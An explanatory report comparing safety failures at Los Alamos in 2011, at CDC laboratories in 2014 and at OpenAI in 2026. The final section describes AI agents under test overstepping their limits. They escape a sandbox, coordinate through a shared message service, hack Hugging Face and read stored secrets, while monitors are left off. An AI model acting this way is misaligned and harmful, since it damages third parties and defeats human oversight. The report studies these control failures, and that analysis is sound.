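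Workers at the Los Alamos plutonium facility, PF-4, make pits, the plutonium cores of US nuclear weapons. They handle the metal in gloveboxes, sealed boxes with gloves fixed into their walls. In 2011, three private firms and the University of California ran the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

### Eight rods and a photograph

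The most detailed account is Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011). A casting crew made the eight items on 4 August and moved them into another glovebox in the same room. A worker from the materials science group arranged for a photographer. The project's lead engineer, who had permission to use that glovebox, planned to hold up each item herself. On 11 August the photographer became free while she was at a late lunch, and the worker went ahead without her.

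He had held a certificate to handle fissile material since 2007, but he had no permission to work in this glovebox. He saw the posted limits but did not read them.

The items were in partitioned canisters with slip-on lids. The canisters reduced the number of neutrons that could pass between items, and the safety calculations were based on the items staying in them. Keeping them there was an administrative control. The worker took the items out and set them on the glovebox floor.

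The glovebox also counted as two locations, each with its own mass limit, and each held four of the rods. He moved four rods from one location to the other so that all eight would fit in the picture. That put the second location about 25 percent over its limit, according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization. If the rods had equal masses, six together would have been within the limit.

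A bar of angle iron wrapped in yellow and black tape marked the boundary between the two locations. The safety analysis classified it as an engineered control, but the worker used it to prop up some of the rods. Staff had left it unfastened so they could clean underneath it and rearrange the glovebox later. The bar was therefore little better than a written rule, because it worked only if people left it in place.

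His experience misled him. In his usual work each glovebox was a single location, so moving things inside one did not break any limit. He normally handled very small quantities, often too small to need an entry in the accounting system, and he had never seen an angle-iron divider. He had also seen all of this plutonium in one place a week earlier, during casting, and concluded that it could safely sit together again. He probably saw no hazard, like the virologists who caught SARS from samples they thought were harmless.

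### Putting the rods back

The engineer came in at about 2:15 p.m. and, after a moment's thought, realized that something was wrong. A casting engineer and several technicians were working in the room, but none of them had reacted. She suggested that the worker put everything back while she reported the problem, and he did.

The rules instead required everyone to pause, leave the material alone, stand at least 15 feet (4.6 meters) away and wait for instructions. A person's hands and body reflect neutrons, as they did at Mayak in 1958, so reaching toward material that is almost critical can start a chain reaction. Don Nichols, then the NNSA's head of safety and health, told the Center for Public Integrity that the correct response is "the opposite of what you want to do". The superintendent at Wood River Junction had made a similar mistake in 1964 when he switched off the stirrer.

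Other people also departed from the rules. The engineer's supervisor told her to let the casting job finish. A technician, unaware that anything had happened, stayed at a computer near the glovebox until managers arrived 20 to 30 minutes later. The criticality specialists reached the room at about 3:15, after walking for ten minutes to a parking garage and searching for their vehicle.

The engineer was leading her first project, and she noticed what more experienced people in the room had missed. But neither she nor the worker had ever been involved in a criticality incident, and although she knew the limits, she was not prepared to respond to a breach.

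### What the investigators found

The laboratory's investigators identified the failure to read the limits as the direct cause. They then looked at how a certified worker could know so little about the glovebox he was using.

Each group at the facility certified its own staff, with no independent examiner. To keep a certificate current, an evaluator watched the worker move material correctly once a quarter, or just checked that the worker's training was up to date. So the certificate covered a much wider range of work than this man ever practiced. The investigators recommended narrowing the duties of workers whose daily work did not cover the full range.

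It was also unclear who controlled the glovebox. In March 2011 managers had announced that every glovebox would have an owner and promised further instructions. The worker and the engineer had both signed to confirm that they had read this notice, but the investigators found no further instructions. Someone drafted a list of owners, but ordinary workers could not see it, and there were no written instructions for getting an owner's permission.

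Planning was just as loose. Photography was usually listed under a general heading at an informal daily planning meeting. Attendance was optional, and sometimes days passed without a meeting.

Haste does not explain the incident. Los Alamos National Laboratory says there was no time pressure, because the rods were going to stay in the glovebox for a month or more. The Center for Public Integrity suggests that the technicians wanted to impress their bosses, but the laboratory's investigators do not mention this motive. The laboratory was investigating itself, which is a reason to be cautious about its account, but most of the causes it listed reflect badly on its managers.

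### How close was it?

The Center for Public Integrity called the incident a near-disaster and wrote that a few more rods nearby would have triggered a chain reaction. Doug Bowen, who led the laboratory's criticality safety group at the time, told the Center's reporters that "they got lucky", because the workers could have brought in more material for the picture. At a training session a few days after the incident, a senior laboratory safety official called it "the most severe event" of its kind in years.

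The laboratory filed the incident as a "management concern" in significance category 3, a low category. Its specialists decided there was no hazard, but they arrived after the rods had been put back. In June 2017 Frank Klotz, the head of the NNSA, responded to the Center for Public Integrity's coverage with a statement defending the laboratory's progress since 2013. The passages quoted in the Center's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) do not cover how close the rods came to criticality.

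Neither side estimates *k*, the multiplication factor, for the eight rods, and the claim about a few more rods comes without a calculation. Analysts set limits so that material stays subcritical even after a plausible mistake, so a quantity 25 percent over the limit can still be far from a chain reaction. However, the analysts had never studied these rods lying loose together on a glovebox floor, so nobody in the room could have known how much margin was left. The incident was a near miss, an event that breaks safety barriers without causing the harm it could have, but the evidence does not show that it was nearly a fatal accident.

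Bowen also said that senior managers delayed calling the specialists because they feared headlines. The laboratory's timeline gives some reason to doubt this, because its operations center contacted the specialists' group around 2:35, about 20 minutes after the engineer noticed the problem.

### A program that relied on experts

The weaknesses existed before the photograph was taken. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal agency that advises the Energy Department but cannot penalize it, sent staff to PF-4 in May 2013. *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Kupferer and McComb, 2013) describes the laboratory's program before 2005 as "expert-based", meaning it depended heavily on what its criticality specialists knew. The NNSA decided in 2005 that the program did not meet its requirements. Bowen said of that period, "We couldn't prove we were safe."

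The laboratory promised to write proper evaluations for all its operations with fissile material. Each evaluation identifies what could go wrong in an operation and which limits would keep the material subcritical. In 2013, 135 of the laboratory's 513 operations still lacked one. Earlier, in 2007, the laboratory found, after the board's staff raised concerns, that the amounts it allowed in some of its storage rooms could go critical. It closed PF-4 for a month and created an internal board to fix the problems, but three years later the Energy Department found no record that the internal board had ever met.

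The laboratory also relied on the skill of the people handling plutonium. About 70 percent of the procedures for fissile operations in PF-4 were "Reference" procedures, which the laboratory's manual reserved for work where it could rely on training and expertise. Workers did not have to keep these procedures at the workstation, and Kupferer and McComb found that they typically did not use them, relying instead on the limits posted on the gloveboxes. But the postings did not need formal approval, and some were unclear or inconsistent.

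During the visit, the board's staff found a container of fissile material in a part of a glovebox where none was allowed. The laboratory evacuated the room, as its rules required. At the meeting the next day, several material handlers and production managers argued that this was not an infraction, because the glovebox held no liquid at the time. They may have been right about the physics, but a limit that experienced staff can waive whenever they think the danger is absent no longer protects them when they are wrong.

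After the photograph, the laboratory revised its certification and requalified its handlers by January 2012. It recorded 16 infractions in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013 alone. At a constant underlying rate, the chance of a half-year that bad would have been about 3 percent. Kupferer and McComb suggested that the effect of the training was wearing off. Closer inspection may also have raised the count, since federal staff found six of the 15 infractions in 2013.

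### Why the specialists left

McLaughlin and colleagues had credited dedicated criticality specialists with part of the fall in accidents at nuclear plants. Los Alamos lost nearly all of its criticality specialists over about 18 months, beginning in 2012.

| | Specialists in post | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 10 | More than 30 |
| Mid-2013 | 2 full-time and 2 part-time, plus 3 part-time contractors | 17 |
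| February 2017 | 10 | 27 |

The figures for 2006 and 2017 come from the safety board and those for 2013 from the laboratory, so the apparent changes in need may partly reflect different methods of counting. An NNSA bulletin gives an even lower figure for the low point in 2013, one junior qualified engineer. Replacing the specialists took years because an engineer needs about 18 months of training to qualify and up to five years to become proficient.

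Bowen said that 12 of the group's 14 members left, and he blamed managers. He said Charles Anderson, an official from one of the contractors, often told him that the laboratory did not need a criticality safety program, and that Anderson could make more money by replacing the team with his own company's employees. Anderson did not respond to the Center's reporters. Bowen had led the group and clearly resented how managers had treated it, so his account needs support from other sources.

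In April 2012, early in the exodus and five years before the press coverage, a group of experts that advises the Energy Department reported that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management". Nichols, who worked for the federal government and not the laboratory, also blamed mismanagement and said that people had "voted with their feet". The photograph probably added to the specialists' frustration, but their complaints about managers went well beyond it.

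There is also written evidence that managers discounted warnings. When the safety board called for more specialists in 2006, the laboratory's director of high-hazard operations replied that the laboratory "does not believe an inadvertent criticality is credible". The license for the Tokaimura plant was based on the same reasoning. But the safety board was an outside body. The claim that managers brushed aside their own specialists is based mostly on statements by those specialists and federal officials, and the evidence includes few examples of specific advice that managers refused.

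The Energy Department paid the contractors bonuses for meeting production goals, which may have influenced the managers. It also offered a bonus for meeting basic criticality standards, though Bowen thought nobody should need a bonus to do that.

### The pause and the restart

In June 2013 four federal safety experts told Neile Miller, the NNSA's acting head, that Los Alamos had too few people who could prevent a criticality accident. Miller telephoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended closing the facility. McMillan, a nuclear physicist who had designed weapons, was at first reluctant because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working. He ordered the pause on 27 June. The safety board sent Kupferer and McComb's findings to the energy secretary on 15 July, so its letter supported a decision McMillan had already made.

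McMillan told staff that the pause would last less than a year. *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that about two-thirds of the work had resumed by July 2014. The most hazardous operations began to resume only in 2016. In March 2017 Klotz announced that all plutonium activities had resumed, but three months later the laboratory still lacked permission to work with plutonium liquids.

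The problems continued after the pause. At the end of 2013, experts commissioned by the laboratory listed nine weaknesses in its safety culture and traced them to a "production focus". In May 2015, more than 60 infractions, some of them years old, were still unresolved. That month, workers put too much plutonium in a waste drum, partly because safety experts had miscalculated how much it could hold.

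In August 2017 a casting crew again put too much material in one place. According to *Oversight panel*, an Associated Press report, workers discovered the mistake three days later, when they moved the piece again, and then failed to report it properly. The laboratory replied that it used "extremely aggressive limits" to prevent an unexpected criticality. Strict limits would make each infraction less dangerous but would not explain why workers again mishandled the response, six years after the photograph.

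The Energy Department reported that Los Alamos broke criticality rules three times as often in 2016 as the department's other 23 nuclear sites combined. The comparison does not adjust for how much plutonium each site handled, although the sites ranged from research reactors to weapons laboratories.

A new contractor, Triad National Security, took over in 2018. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021) reports that Energy Department reviewers still found deficiencies in criticality controls, but judged that none posed a credible risk of an accident because other controls and extra margin remained. The NNSA was harsher about four incidents in 2021, one of which involved too much fissionable material in one area. In a notice of violation quoted in Raw Story's *Nuclear warhead plant slammed for 'significant lack of attention'*, the agency accused the laboratory of a "significant lack of attention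 or carelessness".

### More pits, 2025 and 2026

Pressure to put deadlines and quotas ahead of precautions has since grown. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2015 required Los Alamos to be able to make 30 pits a year by 2026 and 80 by 2027. In April 2025 the safety board reported that the plutonium facility was moving to round-the-clock operation, according to Defense Daily. That August the NNSA set up a team to speed up pit production. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the team's tasks included reducing safety requirements and reevaluating criticality analyses and controls. It also said the NNSA had called for a "production-focused mindset". The laboratory's own experts had identified a similar mindset as the problem in 2013.

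In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue that the NNSA is cutting corners on safety to speed up production. They also oppose the program on other grounds. The inspectors' reports give their concern some support, although some of the changes may be reasonable. In March 2026, for example, Triad brought forward a relaxation of earthquake requirements for most gloveboxes because it would help install new ones more efficiently. Requirements stayed the same for the gloveboxes that protect the public in the main accident scenarios.

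The criticality infractions that the inspectors described in the first half of 2026 were minor. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* describes two containers of fissile material that arrived at a glovebox together and exceeded its mass limit. Indicator lights and a communication system were broken, so staff had been sending runners with messages. Unlike the loose rods in 2011, the two containers were within conditions that the specialists had already analyzed.

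In May workers found a 2.84-liter container in a glovebox where the limit was 2.2 liters. It had been there for about two months, and earlier inspections had missed it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) records that staff discussed making the posted limits easier to read, 13 years after Kupferer and McComb had criticized unclear postings. The NNSA's local office, which oversees the contractor, had about 75 percent of the staff that managers had planned for before the pace of work increased, and it expected to lose more.

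A case in June turned out better. Workers noticed that a glovebox seemed to hold more material than its posting allowed, so they stopped and called the operations center. The criticality specialists found that the amount was safe and the posting was out of date. In their June *Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), the inspectors praised the workers for pausing. The workers used stop-work authority, the recognized power of a worker or safety officer to halt an operation, and left the material for specialists to judge, whereas in 2011 the engineer and the worker tried to fix the problem themselves.

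On 15 June a furnace caught fire inside a glovebox during a test without nuclear material. Staff had left the room, as their permit allowed. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, reports that the safety board counted the fire as the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023, and that most gloveboxes in PF-4 lack the required automatic fire suppression.

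The laboratory's record has since become harder for outsiders to follow. When the board wrote to Congress in July 2026, the Energy Department had not delivered its annual figures on criticality safety, due that January, and had refused eight of the board's requests for access in six months, mostly concerning other sites. The board then stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it and the department reviewed them for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Only one of the board's five seats was filled. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the government's nuclear site in Nevada in late November.

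## The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2014

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the leading US public health agency. It and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the country's main manual on handling pathogens safely. The CDC also helps run the Select Agent Program, which regulates work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers the gravest threats. In the summer of 2014 the public learned of two safety lapses at the CDC, involving anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and one on the NIH campus, involving smallpox. CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reports that the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, called all three serious and troubling.

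Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Most of the evidence comes from the CDC's investigations of itself, in which the agency openly described what its staff did wrong but relied heavily on interviews with those staff.

### Anthrax: a method borrowed from another bacterium

The CDC's bioterrorism laboratory supported about 150 other laboratories that respond to biological threats. In June 2014 it was testing whether a machine that recognizes bacteria by their proteins could identify anthrax faster than the usual methods. The machine was in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, so staff had to kill the bacteria in a level 3 laboratory before moving them there.

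According to CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014), the laboratory's supervisor asked for advice on a method from colleagues who had used the machine on *Brucella*, a different kind of bacterium. Their procedure was to treat the bacteria with ethanol, then with 70 percent formic acid for 10 minutes, and then to add the solvent acetonitrile. To check that nothing was still alive, they spread a little of the extract on a plate of nutrient jelly and watched it for 48 hours. If no bacteria grew, the extract could leave level 3.

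This worked for *Brucella*, which does not form spores. Anthrax bacteria form these dormant cells, which can survive chemicals that kill growing bacteria, so laboratories often pass anthrax extracts through a filter with holes too small for spores.

On 5 June a fairly new scientist used the borrowed method on eight select agents, including a virulent strain of anthrax. A second scientist wondered whether filtering would affect the machine's readings, so they filtered half of each extract to test this, not for safety. After a telephone call with the *Brucella* laboratory, the first scientist believed 24 hours was long enough to watch the plates. All 16 plates were clear the next day, and over the following week the scientist took extracts to level 2 laboratories.

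The CDC discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had meant to sterilize the plates and throw them away after 24 hours, but had trouble opening the sterilizer door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June the second scientist took them out and found anthrax growing on the plate with the unfiltered extract. The CDC acknowledged that if the door had opened, nobody would have known about the mistake.

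### Why the clear plate misled them

The acid had damaged the surviving bacteria or spores, which may have made them slow to grow. Chemicals carried over onto the plate could have slowed their growth further. The CDC therefore doubted that waiting the full 48 hours would have prevented the incident. Nobody in the laboratory had validated the check for anthrax treated this way.

A plate also tests only part of an extract. Suppose an extract contains four living spores and a scientist spreads a tenth of it on a plate. About two times in three, all four spores will be in the other nine-tenths, and the plate will stay clear however long the scientist waits.

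The extracts that left level 3 were probably safer than the plate suggested. They had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, compared with only 10 minutes for the material on the plate. When the CDC later tested the 24-hour treatment, it killed all the growing bacteria but not all the spores. Four colonies grew from 50,000 spores, or about 1 in 12,500. The CDC concluded that it was extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax.

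Managers did not know this in June. Frieden told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the CDC had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. By 30 June it had established that only about half of them could have been exposed, and told the others they could stop. It was hard to work out who had been near the extracts, partly because some staff had followed colleagues into secure areas without swiping their own cards.

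### What the anthrax scientists knew

The supervisor and the scientist, the two people most responsible for the experiment, did not know the published evidence on their method, and the CDC listed their inadequate knowledge of it among the causes. At least two papers, from 2008 and 2012, described how to prepare anthrax for this type of machine, and both required filtering. In the 2012 paper, Drevinek and colleagues concluded that the formic acid method did not sterilize anthrax.

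But they had some of the relevant knowledge. The scientist knew that the laboratory filtered all its anthrax DNA before moving it out of level 3, but assumed that the new extracts did not need filtering because the borrowed procedure did not mention it. Someone who understood that the filter was meant to catch spores would have been less likely to make that assumption.

A similar accident in 2006 should also have prepared the laboratory. It had sent two other laboratories anthrax DNA that it believed was free of live bacteria, and one of them found living anthrax in it. The bioterrorism laboratory then introduced new checks and required its principal investigator to sign off on shipments of DNA from select agents. These measures were too narrow to prevent a very similar accident in 2014, when staff did not follow the DNA rules because they were preparing proteins.

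An even simpler precaution would have been to use a harmless strain, which would have removed most of the danger whatever mistakes followed. The supervisor had asked for virulent strains in case harmless ones gave different readings, but according to the manufacturer, the machine could identify only the species, not the strain. A harmless strain would therefore have been enough for a pilot study.

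The CDC's investigators put most weight on the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. A reviewer could plausibly have known the relevant papers, or at least asked about spores. But outside advisers later found that many CDC laboratories assessed the risks of their research inconsistently or not at all. Many experiments without a proper review presumably did no harm, so the missing plan is a better explanation for the failure to catch the error than for the error itself.

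As in Beijing ten years earlier, staff had moved material out of containment without good evidence that it was dead. The bioterrorism laboratory's staff had expertise in detecting anthrax, but killing it reliably while keeping its proteins intact was a separate skill, and they were new to this procedure.

### H5N1: a 90-minute job in 51 minutes

On 17 January 2014 an experienced CDC flu researcher had to start growing three virus samples. One was H9N2, a bird flu that usually causes mild disease in poultry. The other two were strains of H5N1, a bird flu that can be deadly to people. The accepted practice was to handle the H9N2 first, disinfect the cabinet, and then open the H5N1. Each of these steps takes about 30 minutes.

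CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) uses entry records to reconstruct the morning. The researcher last opened the virus freezer at 10:54 and signed out of the laboratory at 11:45. That left 51 minutes for work that takes at least 90, plus a compulsory shower and a change of clothes. The researcher admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting.

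The whole division was also under pressure to produce data for a February WHO meeting on flu vaccines. It usually supplied half to three-quarters of the data for these meetings. Everyone the investigators interviewed in the division described a heavy load of competing tasks.

Nobody knows exactly which step the researcher skipped, because there were no notes to check and almost six months had passed. The researcher remembered following the correct order, but that order would not explain how H5N1 got into the H9N2. The investigators thought it more likely that the researcher had handled both viruses at once, or had started with the H5N1 and not disinfected the cabinet properly. Genetic tests showed that the contaminant was identical to one of the two H5N1 strains from that morning.

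In March the CDC sent some of the contaminated H9N2 to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Georgia. The CDC team had confirmed that the sample contained H9N2 but had not tested it for other flu viruses. Chickens there died in a way that H9N2 could not explain, and the laboratory's scientists found the H5N1.

### Forty-seven days to reach the top

The poultry laboratory told the CDC team's leader on 23 May. The news then moved slowly:

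| Date in 2014 | Who learned of the contamination |
|---|---|
| 23 May | Leader of the team that had grown the virus |
| 23 June | Branch chief, and a second CDC team that was using the virus |
| 2 July | Director of the flu division |
| 9 July | The CDC's senior leaders and the Select Agent Program |

The team confirmed the contamination on the first day. But the second team had the contaminated virus for another month and learned of the contamination only after its leader asked why a test had given odd results. As far as the CDC knows, the delay exposed no one, because both teams and the poultry laboratory worked at level 3 with extra precautions, the right containment for H5N1.

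The team leader thought there was nothing to report because the virus had never left containment, and worried first that the mistake had wasted a colleague's resources. The official guidance did not describe an unauthorized transfer as a reportable release, and the reporting course the leader had taken included no similar case. The CDC still blamed a lack of sound professional judgement as well as the unclear rules. That seems fair, since the leader could have warned colleagues that they had the wrong virus without a regulation requiring it.

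Ignorance explains the researcher's shortcut much less well than it explains the anthrax error. When interviewed, the researcher described the right precautions. The researcher could have learned these after the accident, but someone experienced with flu almost certainly knew in January that mixing up the two viruses was a danger. The laboratory had no approved written procedure for handling several flu viruses on the same day, even though its branch kept more than 500 documents in its quality system. A written procedure might have helped by requiring a record of each step, but the researcher would still have been 40 minutes short of the time needed before lunch.

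### Smallpox in a cold room

On 1 July 2014 a scientist from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a cold room on the NIH campus, where the FDA had laboratories, and found 12 cardboard boxes on a shelf at the back. They held 327 old glass vials. Six of the vials contained smallpox virus, and tests at the CDC found live virus in at least two of those.

A joint investigation by the FBI and the CDC (2014) found that the room had no inventory, no access log and, as far as anyone could remember, had never been locked. The boxes had probably been there since at least the early 1990s. According to its own review (FDA, 2016), the FDA made no complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when laboratories were supposed to give up their smallpox stocks, or in 2003, when the Select Agent Program began. The NIH inspected the building, but its checklists did not require inspectors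 to look inside boxes.

The scientists who found the vials were experienced, and they improvised. The one who first found them closed the box, washed his hands and fetched a virologist, and the two went back and opened more boxes. About five hours after the discovery, a senior FDA colleague called the NIH's head of occupational safety, who told her to bring the material over. She carried it by hand to another building in a taped cardboard box and heard the vials clinking on the way. If a smallpox vial had broken, the packaging would not have kept the virus from escaping. Investigators later found one broken vial, apparently of spleen tissue, but could not tell when it had broken.

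A panel appointed by the NIH was more forgiving. Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus* lists the improper packaging as a problem but calls the overall response appropriate and thorough. It adds that the storage may once have been standard practice and became dangerous as smallpox disappeared and the rules changed.

Nobody knows who left the vials there or when, so they are poor evidence about whether experts are careless. They are better evidence that a laboratory's safety can depend on dull work that no scientist's research requires, such as keeping lists and opening old boxes.

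### What the outside advisers found

The CDC asked a group of outside experts to examine its laboratories. Their findings, based partly on interviews and a staff survey, appear in the CDC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015). The experts judged the leadership's commitment to safety "inconsistent and insufficient at multiple levels" and found that many staff saw safety as separate from the agency's real mission. Negative answers were most common among people working at biosafety levels 3 and 4.

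Most of the CDC's safety training was online. The agency had no central program in which an instructor watched people work, so the quality of practical training depended on each laboratory. Many scientists saw the agency's safety office as a compliance office without enough expertise in laboratory safety, and in some divisions they had little or no contact with it. Scientists who respect expertise may have had some reason to ignore such an office. The advisers therefore recommended staffing it with people qualified in research or laboratory safety.

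The advisers also reported that a "significant percentage" of staff feared that reporting an incident would harm them or the agency, but gave no figure. In the H5N1 case, the scientists they interviewed had worried about breaking the select agent rules, but none mentioned a similar concern about biosafety. The advisers wanted the CDC to penalize people only for failing to report. This conflicted with the CDC's response to both the anthrax and H5N1 incidents, when it promised "appropriate personnel action" against those involved and so gave scientists who read that promise a new reason not to report incidents.

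The group told the CDC that it "must not see itself as 'special'" and should let outsiders review and accredit its laboratories. This is the closest the report comes to blaming the agency's reputation, but it does not show that pride caused any of the accidents.

### Did the reforms work?

On 11 July 2014 Frieden stopped all biological material from leaving the CDC's level 3 and level 4 laboratories. A working group that reported to him reviewed each laboratory's procedures before letting it resume transfers. The CDC also created a laboratory safety office reporting to the director. Government Executive (2016) reports that Steve Monroe became its head, that the CDC got an extra $7.25 million in fiscal 2015 for priorities including laboratory safety, and that staff were searching about 1,000 rooms for improperly stored select agents.

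The moratorium was the strongest of these changes because it did not rely on each scientist's judgement about whether a sample was dead. But it was temporary, and the rules that replaced it were administrative controls.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked on progress. In July 2015 it found that the CDC had written an agency-wide policy on transporting specimens but still had none on laboratory records or emergencies (GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2015)). Its fuller audit, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), counts the recommendations that the CDC said it had carried out by November 2015:

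| Review | Recommendations | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax incident | 8 | 7 |
| H5N1 incident | 26 | 23 |
| Later Ebola incident | 8 | 8 |
| Outside advisers | 19 | 10 |
| Internal review of the whole agency | 148 | 43 |
| Total | 209 | 91 |

The CDC had carried out 90 percent of the recommendations about particular incidents, but only 32 percent of those about the agency as a whole. Agency-wide changes take longer, and the CDC had split some of the internal review's recommendations into several parts. But the agency had also quickly fixed individual laboratories after 2006, and Frieden told Congress that this had failed to address "the broader pattern of inadequate laboratory safety".

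Until January 2016, well into the reforms, the office that inspected the CDC's laboratories gave each laboratory's results only to that laboratory's supervisor. Senior managers therefore could not easily have spotted a problem that several laboratories shared.

A possible Ebola exposure at a CDC laboratory happened within months of the moratorium, so the first reforms did not prevent every serious lapse. One incident is too few to show whether lapses became rarer. Frieden had also warned that more reports might mean staff had become more willing to admit problems. GAO audited whether the CDC followed reviewers' recommendations, not whether its laboratories became safer.

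The Defense Department made a similar error with anthrax. In May 2015 it reported that one of its laboratories had shipped live anthrax to others after failing to kill it completely. GAO attributed the lapses of 2014 and 2015 partly to gaps in the science of inactivation, and also to broken rules and weak oversight. The CDC's scientists could have learned about the problem with formic acid from the literature, but the field still needed to develop more reliable methods. Another audit, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), found that nobody knew how many times inactivation had failed in US laboratories between 2003 and 2015.

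Outside enforcement was weak too. GAO found that the Select Agent Program had referred failed inactivations at various laboratories for investigation and possible penalties, but not two that happened in 2014 within the Department of Health and Human Services. That department includes the CDC and helps run the program. Favoritism could explain the difference, but so could the program's lack of consistent written criteria for referrals. Still, GAO described federal oversight of these laboratories as "fragmented and self-policing".

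## OpenAI's containment failure of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private collections of code. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models also broke into OpenAI's own research systems but did not harm its customers' data.

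OpenAI was testing how well agents, AI models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own, could break into computer systems. Unlike the anthrax at the CDC, which stayed where the scientists put it, the agents could therefore search for gaps in their own containment.

Most of the evidence comes from the technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August. OpenAI was investigating itself, as the CDC had done. Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed the company that week, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), so it had a legal reason to word its admissions carefully.

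### Who knew what, and when

The main test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents left each other messages on a shared internal service and reached the internet | An internal team | Nothing that reached the leaders of incident response |
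| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity by agents | On-call responders | Investigated, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded the shared service and it failed | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Staff who read the announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
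| 19–21 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | Responders, then senior executives | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

OpenAI does not say in its account which team saw the agents' behavior in May, what that team concluded, or whether the team could have halted the training.

The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network, but on 27 June they advised letting the test continue. The agents had gained administrator control of that service the day before, but the responders apparently did not discover this until after the outage.

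On 5 July the responders took the service offline, so they had the power to interrupt work. But their leaders did not know about the agents' message board, although the May team and the on-call responders had both seen it. They treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software, revoking passwords, blocking the flaw that the agents had used and reporting it to the software's maker. Agents found another way to the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The CDC's checks on anthrax DNA after 2006 had been too narrow in the same way.

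The break-in at Hugging Face was conspicuous. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, did this review with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

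An alert on 19 July finally exposed the agents. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI then acted much more forcefully, blocking the test across the company and, by 25 July, stopping all training and use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. But on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down.

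### Testing with the safeguards off

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards. It wanted to measure the most damage a model could do, so that it could design suitable protection before release. A model that refused to attack anything would score zero however dangerous its skills were, and the company might then release it with too little protection.

Los Alamos also ran its Godiva assembly past the critical point on purpose, but the operators were a quarter of a mile away. Anyone who removes one barrier for a test needs other barriers that do not depend on it. For an AI model that can break into computers, the other barriers are close monitoring, someone ready to stop the test, and isolation that holds even if one component fails.

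The isolation depended too heavily on one component. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach a shared service that had one. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws.

The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning and flagged suspicious behavior. It says it ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. Reading an agent's reasoning does not change its score, so the monitors would not have interfered with the purpose of the tests. The computing power required may have been a factor, as OpenAI has since said it is using much more of it for monitoring.

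OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. A separate safeguard, in which another model reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

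These estimates are probably optimistic. OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and it described some of the experiments as preliminary. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The test continued after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" capability threshold. Only models at the "Critical" threshold also needed them during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European rules may not cover the internal model at all.

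### Ordinary neglect or a new kind of hazard?

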